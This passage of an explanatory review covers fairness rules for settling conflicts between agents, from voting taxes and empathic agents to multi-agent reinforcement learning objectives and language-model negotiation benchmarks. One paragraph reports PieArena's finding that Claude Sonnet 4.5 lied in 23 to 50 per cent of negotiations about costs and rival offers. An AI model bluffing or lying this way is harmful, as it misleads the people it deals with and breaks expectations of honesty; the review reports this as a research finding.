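Coalitions can still cheat. Suppose A gains 80 by going first, and two other robots each lose 30. If both of their owners declare a loss of 100, A has to wait. Neither owner pays, because the other's declaration alone would have stopped A. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* also mentions as drawbacks that the agents have no privacy about their preferences and that a central party has to count the votes.

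The declared values also cannot determine how the work is divided, because agents would then understate their values to do less. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest fixing the shares in advance, for instance by dividing the work equally.

An agent must also work out its true values before it can declare them. In a blocks example with three agents, Ephrati and Rosenschein first have each agent assign value only to states that fully achieve its goal. The agent with the most valuable goal wins and pays a tax of 3. If the agents instead value each state by how much work it would leave them, they choose a state one move away from everyone's goal, and nobody pays. The tax makes honesty worthwhile in both cases, but the result depends on how the designers translate goals into numbers.

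### Empathic agents

An agent can also try to resolve a conflict without negotiating, by considering everyone's utilities itself. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, propose an agent that carries out its preferred joint plan if that plan is acceptable to all, and otherwise maximises an aggregate of everyone's utilities. The agents' shared values and rules determine what is acceptable. The rules can, for example, spare an agent from large sacrifices for others. The aggregate can be a sum or a product, and Kampik and colleagues use the product in their examples to discourage inequality.

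In one example, vehicles A and B reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. A needs 20 time units to pass through and B needs 10. Each loses 0.01 for every unit it waits, so the payoffs are (1, 0.8) if A drives first and (0.9, 1) if A waits. Both the sum and the product are larger if A waits.

The simplest version of the algorithm still leads to a crash. Each vehicle prefers the plan in which it drives and the other waits, and since both plans are acceptable, both vehicles drive. Kampik and colleagues fix this in two ways. A "lazy" agent gives up its favourite plan if it would do worse when the others also pursue theirs. A "full" agent considers all the Nash equilibria among acceptable plans and picks the one with the largest product of utilities. With either fix, A waits and B drives.

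Another example has two agents who each choose a concert.

| Concert | Both attend (A, B) | A attends without B | B attends without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | (6, 1.1) | 1 | 1 |
| Stravinsky | (5, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Mozart | (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |

The Stravinsky venue has banned A, so any plan that sends A there is unacceptable. Kampik and colleagues report that the simplest agents miss each other and each get a utility of 1, the lazy agents meet at Mozart, and the full agents meet at Bach.

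The result for the full agents seems to be a mistake. Once A cannot go to Stravinsky, meeting at Mozart is an equilibrium, because either agent would get only 1 by going elsewhere. Its product is 3 × 4 = 12, versus 6.6 for Bach, so the full algorithm should choose it. The paper adjusts the utilities as if B, rather than A, were banned from the Stravinsky concert. A would then leave Mozart to hear Stravinsky alone, for a payoff of 4, so meeting at Mozart is no longer an equilibrium.

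The choice of aggregate also matters here, since Bach has the higher sum, 7.1 to 7. B benefits from A's ban, because without it Mozart would again not be an equilibrium and the full algorithm would send both agents to Stravinsky, where B gets only 2.

Kampik and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a fully observable world and agents that all run the same algorithm. Without these assumptions, an empathic agent is easy to exploit. If vehicle A could convince B that waiting would leave A with a utility of 0.7 instead of 0.9, letting A go first would maximise the product of their utilities. The shared system of values offers some protection, because it assigns utilities to consequences that both vehicles can observe, such as waiting times. It helps less in the concert example, because A cannot check how much B enjoys Mozart.

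### Settling for an equilibrium

Agents that cannot bind themselves to a joint plan may prefer one that none of them has a reason to abandon. *Game-Theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning* (Jordán and Onaindia, 2015) uses two linked games to look for such plans. Each agent starts with a short list of its own plans. In the experiments, a plan is worth 10 for each goal it achieves, minus the number of steps it takes and a penalty for delays.

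An inner game schedules each combination of plans. At every step, each agent either takes its next action or waits, and some actions cannot happen at the same time. The algorithm works backwards through the tree of possible moves to find a schedule in which every choice is in the agent's own interest at that point. The resulting payoffs form the payoff table for an outer game, where the agents choose their plans and settle on a Nash equilibrium.

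In one problem, with a penalty of 1 for each step of delay, the outer game has two pure-strategy equilibria, with payoffs (15, 14) and (14, 15). Both have the highest total payoff in the table, so the agents lose no joint utility as long as they agree on which one to play. If each agent chooses its plan from the equilibrium it prefers, the two plans have no workable schedule.

Raising the penalty for waiting to 3.5 per step leads to an inefficient equilibrium. Both agents use a four-step plan that achieves both of their goals, and each has to wait two steps, so each gets 20 − 4 − 7 = 9. If B gave up one of its goals, neither would have to wait. B would still get 9, but A would get 16. The total would rise from 18 to the maximum of 25, so the equilibrium falls 28 per cent short. Maximising the sum would lead to (16, 9), and so would maximising the product if the agents cannot use lotteries.

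Jordán and Onaindia call (9, 9) the only equilibrium, but in their table (16, 9) is also one, because B gains nothing by switching. The agents could therefore avoid the loss by agreeing to choose the equilibrium with the largest total utility. This would not work if B even slightly preferred to achieve both goals late, because (16, 9) would then not be an equilibrium, and A would lose about 7 for a tiny gain to B. A small side payment would solve the problem, if the agents could make one.

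*A Non-cooperative Game-Theoretic Approach for Conflict Resolution in Multi-agent Planning* (Jordán, Torreño Lerma and colleagues, 2021) presents FENOCOP, a later system of this kind. Its scheduling algorithms return a fair, Pareto-efficient equilibrium for a given combination of plans. But the outer game selects a Nash equilibrium between combinations, so an efficient schedule may belong to an inefficient choice of plans.

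Jordán and Onaindia defend equilibrium planning by arguing that the plan with the highest total utility may not reflect how self-interested agents would act. This is a good reason for separate owners without enforceable contracts to use equilibrium planning, but not for a company that runs the whole fleet. They also warn that the computation grows exponentially, so their method suits a few short plans rather than a complete planning problem.

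When there are several equilibria, a planner can look for a fair one. *Fair Coordination in Strategic Scheduling* (2025) finds that this is computationally manageable for many definitions of fairness when agents choose among identical machines. The fairness conditions make the search easier because they leave fewer assignments to check. How much efficiency the agents lose by insisting on a fair equilibrium is still an open question.

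## Training agents on a sum, a product or a minimum

A planner needs a value for each joint plan before it can compare them. In *reinforcement learning*, agents learn these values by trying actions, receiving rewards and gradually changing their behaviour to get more reward. When several agents learn together, the developer has to decide whose rewards each agent should try to increase. Agents trained only on their own rewards can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so developers often give the whole team one objective.

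Each agent has a *policy*, which sets the probability of every action in every situation and depends on many adjustable parameters. Agent j's *expected return*, V_j, is the total reward it gets on average under the team's current policies, usually with later rewards discounted. A conflict-resolution rule becomes a training objective when the developer feeds these returns into it:

- for the sum, V₁ + … + Vₙ;
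- for the product, log V₁ + … + log Vₙ;
- for the minimum, the smallest of V₁, …, Vₙ.

### Why the logarithm favours agents with low returns

Many learning algorithms follow the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the objective fastest. For the sum, this is ∇V₁ + … + ∇Vₙ, where ∇V_j is the gradient of agent j's return. Since the derivative of log V is 1/V, the gradient for the product is

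∇V₁/V₁ + … + ∇Vₙ/Vₙ.

The algorithm estimates these gradients from experience. After each joint action, it estimates every agent's *advantage*, A_j, which is how much better agent j now expects to do than it usually does from that situation. Under the sum, an action becomes more likely if the total of the advantages tends to be positive. Under the product, the algorithm first divides each advantage by that agent's return, so a unit of reward for an agent that expects 2 counts ten times as much as a unit for an agent that expects 20. Under the minimum, only the worst-off agent's advantage counts.

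Suppose the two corridor robots have learned policies that earn them (80, 20), and a small change would give B one more unit and A two fewer. The sum would fall by 1, so training on the sum favours the opposite change. The logarithm of the product would rise at a rate of 1/20 − 2/80 = 0.025, so training on the product shifts the payoffs towards B. It stops at the Nash solution, (60, 30), where B's gain of 1/30 equals A's loss of 2/60.

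This objective fixes the disagreement point at zero, because it multiplies the returns themselves, not gains over some other payoff. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy maximises the sum, but it can change which one maximises the product. If both robots received an extra 120 whatever they did, the product would be (120 + x)(180 − x/2), which is largest at x = 120, so A would go first all day. A developer who adds a constant to avoid taking the logarithm of a negative number therefore also changes the rule.

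### Seven agents and a dirty river

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) compared the sum with the product in CleanUp, a standard test game. Agents earn a reward for each apple they harvest, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes time away from harvesting. Seven agents, each with its own neural networks and a limited view of the map, trained on either the sum or the product.

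By the end of training, the team that learned from the product gathered about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents got similar amounts. The team that learned from the sum levelled off near 40. Two of its agents harvested while the others cleaned or did nothing. Its Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was near 0.8. With seven agents, the index is 0.71 if two of them split everything equally and 0.86 if one takes everything, so one of the two harvesters probably got much more than the other.

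The sum of the returns is essentially the number of apples gathered, and both teams could have used the policies that gathered 120. A perfect optimiser of the sum would therefore have done at least as well as the other team. The experiment is evidence about what the learning algorithm finds, not about which outcome has the highest sum. The highest total might even require specialists, since an agent that both cleans and harvests has to walk back and forth. If so, a better optimiser of the sum would gather more apples but could still leave them very unevenly divided.

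Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result to how the sum assigns credit. Every agent receives the reward for everyone's apples, so an idle agent gets as much as a busy one and learns little about its own actions. The logarithm helps because it reduces the influence of agents that already harvest a lot. The first apples of an agent that has hardly harvested anything carry a large weight, which pushes it to keep exploring.

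A second experiment supports this explanation. Each agent i maximised

log V_i + w × (the sum of log V_j over the other agents),

where w is between 0 and 1. At w = 1 all the agents share the product objective, and at w = 0 each is selfish. Of the weights tested, 0.7 produced the most apples. The fully cooperative setting did worst, both in apples and in equality, although it was the only one that trained the agents on exactly the team's objective. A little selfishness seems to have made each agent's own contribution easier to learn from. With w at 0.2, the harvest fell again because agents had less reason to clean.

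In a Prisoner's Dilemma, we can calculate the weight w that each player must place on the other's payoff to sustain cooperation. If we add 1 to each of Baumann's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting against a cooperator then gains 1 and reduces the other player's payoff by 3, so with plain payoffs w must be at least 1/3 to make cooperation worthwhile. With logarithms, the gain is log(5/4) and the other player's loss is log 4, so w only has to be about 0.16. The logarithm always lowers this threshold, because it shrinks gains at the top and magnifies losses at the bottom.

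The experiment's design probably made a fair outcome easier to reach. Xu and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps so that agents who started near the apples would have an advantage. Their objective takes the logarithm separately for each starting position and then averages, so an agent cannot make up for a bad start with a good one in another episode. For example, if there are two equally likely starts, one pair of policies might give the two agents rewards of (9, 1) from the first start and (1, 9) from the second, while another pair gives (4, 4) from both. Each agent averages 5 under the first pair and 4 under the second, but the objective ranks the second pair higher because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1.

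Apples also grew back fast enough that, with seven agents, one agent's harvest took little from the others. Xu and colleagues tested only this game. They suggest repeating the experiment with scarcer apples and with stronger algorithms for maximising the sum.

### Between the sum and the minimum

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, June 2026) is a follow-up that uses stronger algorithms. It trains agents on the alpha-fairness family, which runs from the sum at α = 0 through the product at α = 1 towards the minimum as α grows. The algorithm divides each agent's advantage by (ν + V_j)^α, where ν is a small constant (0.1 in the experiments). If ν is ignored, each unit of advantage for an agent with a tenth of another's return counts about 3 times as much as the other's at α = 0.5, 10 times at α = 1 and 32 times at α = 1.5.

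The agents update their policies one after another, in random order. Each agent accounts for the changes earlier agents made, and a penalty keeps each change small. Xu and colleagues prove that the team's objective never falls under this procedure, and that any joint policy the procedure settles near is a Nash equilibrium for that objective.

This guarantee still allows outcomes that are worse for every agent. In Tennenholtz's election, where two agents get nothing unless they vote for the same leader, both voting for the worse leader is also a Nash equilibrium. Each gets 1 instead of 3, but neither can do better by changing only its own vote. A team in CleanUp could get stuck in the same way if each agent's role is a best response to the others' roles. The proof also assumes that agents see the full state of the game and receive only positive rewards, and the practical algorithms only approximate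 the procedure it covers.

With these algorithms, the fair objectives no longer had a large advantage over the sum in total apples. In CleanUp, now with 500-step episodes, Xu and colleagues describe the advantage as minimal. The earlier product-based algorithm seemed to do better than the new ones. In a second game, Common Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents have to leave some unpicked. Agents trained on the fair objectives gathered slightly more apples there than agents trained on the sum, and divided them more equally. Higher values of α mostly led to more equal outcomes in both games.

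The follow-up changed both the episode length and the algorithms, so it is unclear which change closed the gap. Either way, the threefold difference in the first experiment seems specific to that set-up, while the gain in equality has held up better.

Training became unstable when α was above 1. At high values, agents that do well barely affect the objective, and progress depends on the worst learner. If that agent fails to explore, the others get little useful guidance, and the gradients become erratic. One algorithm's harvest in CleanUp dropped sharply several times at α = 1.5. Training on the minimum itself would be harder still, since it depends only on the worst-off agent.

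Both sets of experiments involve small teams. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) describes earlier work on fair objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning as limited to very few agents. Its method handles thousands of agents, but they choose from ready-made plans instead of learning policies.

### Selfish agents with a fair mediator

Agents with different owners may not accept a common objective. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025), each agent maximises its own return, while a separate mediator learns to choose which agent leads at each step. The leader acts first, and the others respond in their own immediate interest. The mediator tries to maximise the smallest return in the group.

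One test is a version of the game of Chicken. A leader who goes straight gets 7 and the other player gets 2, while swerving reverses these payoffs. If the leader brakes, both get 6. An episode has four steps, so the most the worse-off player can get is 24, which happens when the leader brakes at every step. If the same player led and went straight every time, the other would get only 8. If the players took turns leading and going straight, each would get 18.

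The mediator keeps track of what each agent has earned. An agent that takes 7 now is less likely to lead later, and agents learn to brake because leading is valuable. This incentive fails at the last step, when there is no later turn to lose. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore add a final stage in which the mediator can threaten to transfer rewards from one agent to another.

With both incentives, the mediator reached the optimum in two-player and four-player Chicken, averaged over five training runs. It came close in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the leader gets 2 and the follower 1 if the leader cooperates, and the leader gets 3 and the follower −2 if the leader defects. For two players, the optimum in this game is 6 each, which requires them to lead equally often and always cooperate. Without the final stage, agents sometimes defected at the end. When the mediator also ignored past earnings,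 leaders switched between fair and unfair actions.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also had agents collect resources on a grid. Some resources gave the leader a reward of 5 and the follower 1, while others gave each agent 4. Where the unequal resources tempted both agents, only the full mediator consistently led them to the equal ones.

In all three games, the fair action also produces the largest total: 12 instead of 9 in Chicken, 3 instead of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 8 instead of 6 on the grid. Training a mediator on the sum would reward the same actions, regardless of who led. The results are good evidence that choosing the leader can make selfish agents cooperate, but none of the games is like the corridor, where raising the minimum reduces the total by a third. The owners would also have to give the mediator authority over who goes first and over some of their rewards.

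### Models that propose a settlement

Instead of training the agents, a developer can train a model to propose a settlement from both sides' preferences. Imitating past agreements is not enough, because people often settle for less than they could get. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) uses a *diffusion model*, which turns random numbers into a pair of utilities in many small steps. In the last steps, the system also pushes the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from payoffs below either side's outside option.

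Every proposal was individually rational. On a scale where the exact Nash solution scores 100 per cent, the proposals scored 99.45 per cent on artificial data. They scored 88.67 per cent on Deal or No Deal, a set of negotiations over books, hats and balls, but 54.24 per cent on CaSiNo, where people negotiate over food, water and firewood for a camping trip.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) presents a later system that steers towards good scores on three other measures instead of aiming at the Nash solution.

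- The *individual rationality rate* is the share of proposals that give both agents more than their no-deal payoff. The main tests set that payoff to 0, so any positive utility passes.
- The *security gap* is the total amount by which the agents fall short of a reference share. An agent's reference share is the value of its favourite half of the items, rounded up, so with three items it is the value of the best two. Singh calls this a security level, but an agent cannot guarantee itself that much.
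- The *symmetry gap* is the difference between the two utilities divided by their sum. Singh treats up to 0.15 as acceptable.

Each agent's utilities sum to 1 across the items. The table compares the system with the Nash solution, chosen from the eight ways to allocate three whole items.

| Data | Method | Security gap | Symmetry gap | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Nash | 0.030 | 0.182 | 1.393 |
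| Artificial | Conditional Graph Diffusion | 0.000 | 0.099 | 1.353 |
| CaSiNo | Nash | 0.397 | 0.283 | 1.103 |
| CaSiNo | Conditional Graph Diffusion | 0.008 | 0.021 | 1.071 |
| Deal or No Deal | Nash | 0.635 | 0.136 | 1.365 |
| Deal or No Deal | Conditional Graph Diffusion | 0.009 | 0.006 | 1.351 |

The system's total is 1 to 3 per cent below that of the Nash solution, and at least 99.7 per cent of its proposals are individually rational. Its reported gaps are much smaller than the Nash solution's, but Singh measures them on the pair of utilities the system generates, before a final step converts that pair into the nearest real allocation. The totals, and all the figures for the Nash solution, come from real allocations.

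Suppose two campers both value food at 5/12, water at 4/12 and firewood at 3/12, and each camper's reference share is 9/12. The system could propose payoffs of (9/12, 9/12), which have no security gap or symmetry gap, but the campers cannot achieve them because the payoffs from any allocation add up to 1. The nearest allocation gives food to one camper and the rest to the other, for payoffs of (5/12, 7/12). This is also the Nash solution, and it would have a security gap of 0.5 and a symmetry gap of 0.17.

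The CaSiNo results must involve cases like this. An agent's best two items out of three are worth at least 2/3, so the reference shares add up to at least 1.33. The best allocations have an average total of about 1.10, so the average security gap of real allocations cannot be below 0.23, far above the 0.008 in the table. The loss of 1 to 3 per cent is real, but the table does not establish how much fairness is gained in return. The Nash solution would also look more equal if the campers could toss a coin for the larger share.

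Most of the system's good scores come from the steering. Without it, only 7 per cent of the proposals for CaSiNo and 4 per cent of those for Deal or No Deal gave both agents a positive utility. Also steering towards higher utilities raised the CaSiNo total from 1.071 to 1.103, the same as under the Nash solution, without retraining.

For small negotiations, a direct search is also faster. Checking all eight allocations took 0.05 milliseconds, while the diffusion model took about 350. Singh estimates that the search would become slower than the model at about 17 items, but the model's final step also has to search every allocation. A trained model would be more useful if it could work out preferences the parties had not stated. The system reads the parties' dialogue for this purpose, but leaving the dialogue out made no clear difference to the total on either set of human negotiations.

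## How language-model agents divide gains in negotiation

Two language models can negotiate without any rule for dividing the gains. Each is told what its side wants and instructed to do well for that side, and they exchange messages until they agree or run out of rounds. The rules can still be used to judge the result. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, use a game in which an item is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, so a sale creates a gain of 20. As with the vendors' side payments, the Nash, egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-loss rules all divide the gain equally, at a price of 50, while maximising the sum only requires that the two trade. In talks about several issues, the rules can lead to different deals, and the negotiators can also fall short of the largest possible total gain.

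### How much of the possible gain they reach

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and total price of a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and both sides got nothing if they had no deal after ten rounds. The nine models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9 per cent of the talks ended in a deal, and the pairs achieved 95.4 per cent of the largest possible combined gain. The companies' three top models achieved 98.9 per cent of that gain, and their three weakest achieved 91.0 per cent.

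The pairs needed about three rounds to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 in the game's theoretical equilibrium. The agents knew that each round of delay made a deal worth less, and after this discounting they kept only 66 per cent of the largest possible total. A round between two programs takes seconds, so how much of this loss is real depends on how much the delay harms their owners.

Negotiations over several issues leave more room for error. In *PieArena*, 23 pairs of business students negotiated a job offer and averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale of total gains. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.960, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754, both significantly below the students. The researchers then added software that tracked both sides' interests and planned each round. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 0.903, GPT-5's barely changed, and no model still scored significantly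 below the students.

The weaker models may have needed help with planning more than with understanding the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could mostly tell what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this knowledge to trade concessions over several turns.

Generosity can also reduce the total gain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1 for the other colours. Groups of language models and groups of statistical agents written for the task then played the same games. The benchmark was the largest total possible without leaving any player worse off than if they had not traded, as in the restricted sum rule that Pivato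 describes.

The statistical agents reached 74 to 80 per cent of this benchmark, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62 per cent and people 59 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed between 42 and 45 per cent in all versions.

The statistical agents did best because they proposed and accepted only trades from which they gained, so every completed trade raised the total. People tended to offer one chip for one. The language models often offered several chips for one, sometimes at a loss, and the other models usually accepted. If the proposer loses 2 on a trade, the total rises only if the recipient gains more than 2. Early giveaways also left the models without the chips they needed for better trades later. In a negotiation over a single price, by contrast, a selfish demand cannot raise the total and may prevent a deal. Each type of agent played only with its own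 kind, so the experiment does not show how much the language models would lose to the statistical agents.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. The three top models always followed this instruction when they negotiated with copies of themselves, but 19.2 per cent of the weakest models' negotiations ended in a loss for one side. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2 per cent, followed by Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0 per cent. These were the only two models that did not reason at length before answering. In most of the negotiations that ended in a loss, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

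*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models each negotiate a price 1,800 times with a simulated opponent. In a third of these negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. Twelve models, including GPT-4o-mini, never made the mistake of agreeing to a deal in these cases, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 0.17 per cent of them.

The difference probably comes from the arithmetic. An agent negotiating a price only has to compare an offer with its own limit, while the buyer in the supply contract has to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand before it knows whether an offer is profitable. Individual rationality is therefore harder to ensure when payoffs are complicated, and a separate program that calculates each side's profit before that side signs would be a useful safeguard.

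### Shares depend on the role as well as the model

In *PieArena*, GPT-5 also negotiated with students at the end of a business-school course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, it captured 60.3 per cent of the gain on average. In 40 negotiations about a job, each covering seven issues, the students captured 53.8 per cent, which was not a significant advantage.

The comparison suggests that GPT-5's advantage is larger when only a price is at stake, but the negotiations also differed in other ways. The students always played the seller in the property negotiation but played both roles in the job negotiation. They had also just received coaching on negotiations with several issues. Roles can greatly affect how the gain is divided. When Liang and Xu's models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 91 per cent of the gain with Qwen3-Max, 54 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro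 and 38 per cent with GPT-5.2.

Qwen3-Max's 91 per cent reflects its weakness as a seller as much as its strength as a buyer. For the pairs of different models, the table removes this ambiguity by averaging each model's shares over both roles.

| First model against second model | First model's share as buyer | First model's share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro against GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 57.0% | 56% |
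| Gemini 3 Pro against Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 38.8% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 40.9% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 64.8% | 59% |

An owner whose agent buys and sells equally often would therefore come fairly close to an equal division in all four pairings. An owner who always sells through Qwen3-Max would do much worse, averaging 27 per cent against the other two top models.

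Ríos and colleagues found similar differences between roles when they tested six models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played 120 games as seller and 120 as buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the second-highest payoff as a seller but did poorly as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both. The models' payoffs differed more than they should have if better reasoning led all models to the same bargaining solution.

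### What happens when one agent is more capable

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of capability gaps. Over 30 models played more than 5,000 games in which they divided items, negotiated a treaty or chose public projects to fund. The study measured general capability by the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable models increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker opponents.

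Replacing one agent with a stronger model can leave the other worse off even if the total gain grows. Suppose two equally capable agents would share a gain of 80 equally, and replacing one with a stronger model raises the total to 100. The weaker agent still gets 40 if the stronger one takes 60 per cent, but only 35 if the stronger one takes 65 per cent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee an improvement for both sides.

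The type of game also matters, but the evidence on how is mixed. The thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) compares shares with the Nash bargaining solution when agents divide items or negotiate a treaty, and with a cost-sharing rule when they fund projects from a scarce budget. It reports the strongest signs of exploitation in the first two games, while failure to coordinate was the main problem in the third. But the later paper describes treaty negotiations as the game where capability gaps had the most stable effects. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that more capability does not always help when competition is strong.

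Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how a gap in model capability affects trades of real goods. Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. In two of the four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The mean price was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

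People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus scored 4.05 and deals made by Haiku scored 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. The prices do not show how the gains were divided, because the experiment did not fix what each item was worth to its buyer and seller.

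Among strong models, general capability is a less reliable guide to how much of the gain a model keeps. In *TERMS-Bench*, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in at least 95 per cent of the cases where one was possible, but these models kept very different shares of the gain. The last column of the table counts failed talks as zero.

| Agent | Deals, where possible | Share of gain when it made a deal | Overall share |
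|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Program with fixed 30% concessions | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, and Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, kept 64.0 per cent, more than GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4, the other models, kept between 53 and 62 per cent. The opponent was a program with fixed behaviour, so a share of 69 per cent measures how well a model handles that program. The same model might get much less from an equally capable opponent. These models were all available by May 2026, and their shares may not be a good guide to those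 of later models.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that capability predicts which agent takes more, while Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker is a better predictor than its capability. These findings may be compatible because the studies compare different sets of models. The first covers models from weak to strong, and the second compares each company's top model, though these are not necessarily equally capable. A large gap in capability could give the stronger agent an advantage, while differences in style could decide the outcome between models of similar strength.

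Extra reasoning time made little difference to shares in either study. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found no reliable gain from it. Liang and Xu found that more reasoning by GPT-5.2 shortened the talks but did not significantly change the undiscounted total or the buyer's share.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of a model as a strategy in a larger game and looks for that game's equilibria. Among nine language-model variants and several simpler agents, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of total gain and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit, so strength and fairness seem to go together. This does not contradict the results on capability gaps, because an agent that resists exploitation need not exploit others, and two strong agents may divide the gains fairly even if either would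 take advantage of a weaker one.

### When holding out pays

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found no trade-off between demanding more and reaching a deal among the best negotiators. In 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, the top model had both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate. It opened with an ambitious price and then conceded gradually. The most accommodating model, when buying, got the smallest share and made the fewest deals.

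Agents can still lose deals by bargaining too hard. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run an online business and bargain with suppliers, found that the agents with the best terms per deal sometimes held out until talks collapsed. In *TERMS-Bench*, GLM-5.1 likewise had the largest share per deal, but it lost its overall lead to Claude Opus 4.6 because it failed to agree in almost 5 per cent of the cases where a deal was possible. The successful agents in the study by Bergemann and colleagues opened high but were willing to make concessions.

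Training can change both an agent's share of the gain and how often it reaches a deal. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the deal rate but reduced the share. The reward was the same for a sensible refusal and a bad acceptance, so the models learned to close deals.

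Many models give way to a stubborn opponent. Smithline and colleagues found that a simple program with a rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. Most agents in *TERMS-Bench* also kept the least when their opponent used hardball tactics. Models can also apply pressure by bluffing, and *PieArena* found more of this when only a price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying was 23.3 per cent in negotiations over several issues and 50.4 per cent in those over a single price, where claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check.

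Ríos and colleagues argue that opening offers act as anchors, pulling the final price towards them. In 100 games between copies of the same model, the correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they measured both prices relative to the two sides' valuations, which changed from game to game. If a seller always opened at 50 and settled at 45, the two relative prices would still rise and fall together. The models often opened at round numbers such as 50, whatever the item was worth to the seller, so an opponent could learn to predict their opening offers.

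The owner's instructions can also affect the division. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose by waiting another round. When the seller was much more patient, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13 per cent of the gain, but it got 40 per cent. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71 per cent instead of the predicted 91. The agents responded to bargaining power but stayed closer to equal shares than predicted. Patience explained far more of the variation in shares than the buyer's type, the order of offers or the model's tier, though all four together explained only about 15 per cent.

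In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices. The two results are compatible because the instruction changed only an agent's manner, whereas the patience figures changed what both agents believed they would lose by refusing an offer.

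## Safety when agents follow different rules

In most of the negotiations between language models, the two sides reached a deal because at least one of them gave way. Agents built to insist on a particular rule may reach no deal, even if each rule is defensible. Suppose A's owner builds it to insist on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (72, 24), and B's owner builds it to insist on the egalitarian outcome, (40, 40). A demands 72, which would leave at most 24 for B, but B demands 40. The robots block the corridor and both get 0, although either rule would have given A at least 40 and B at least 24.

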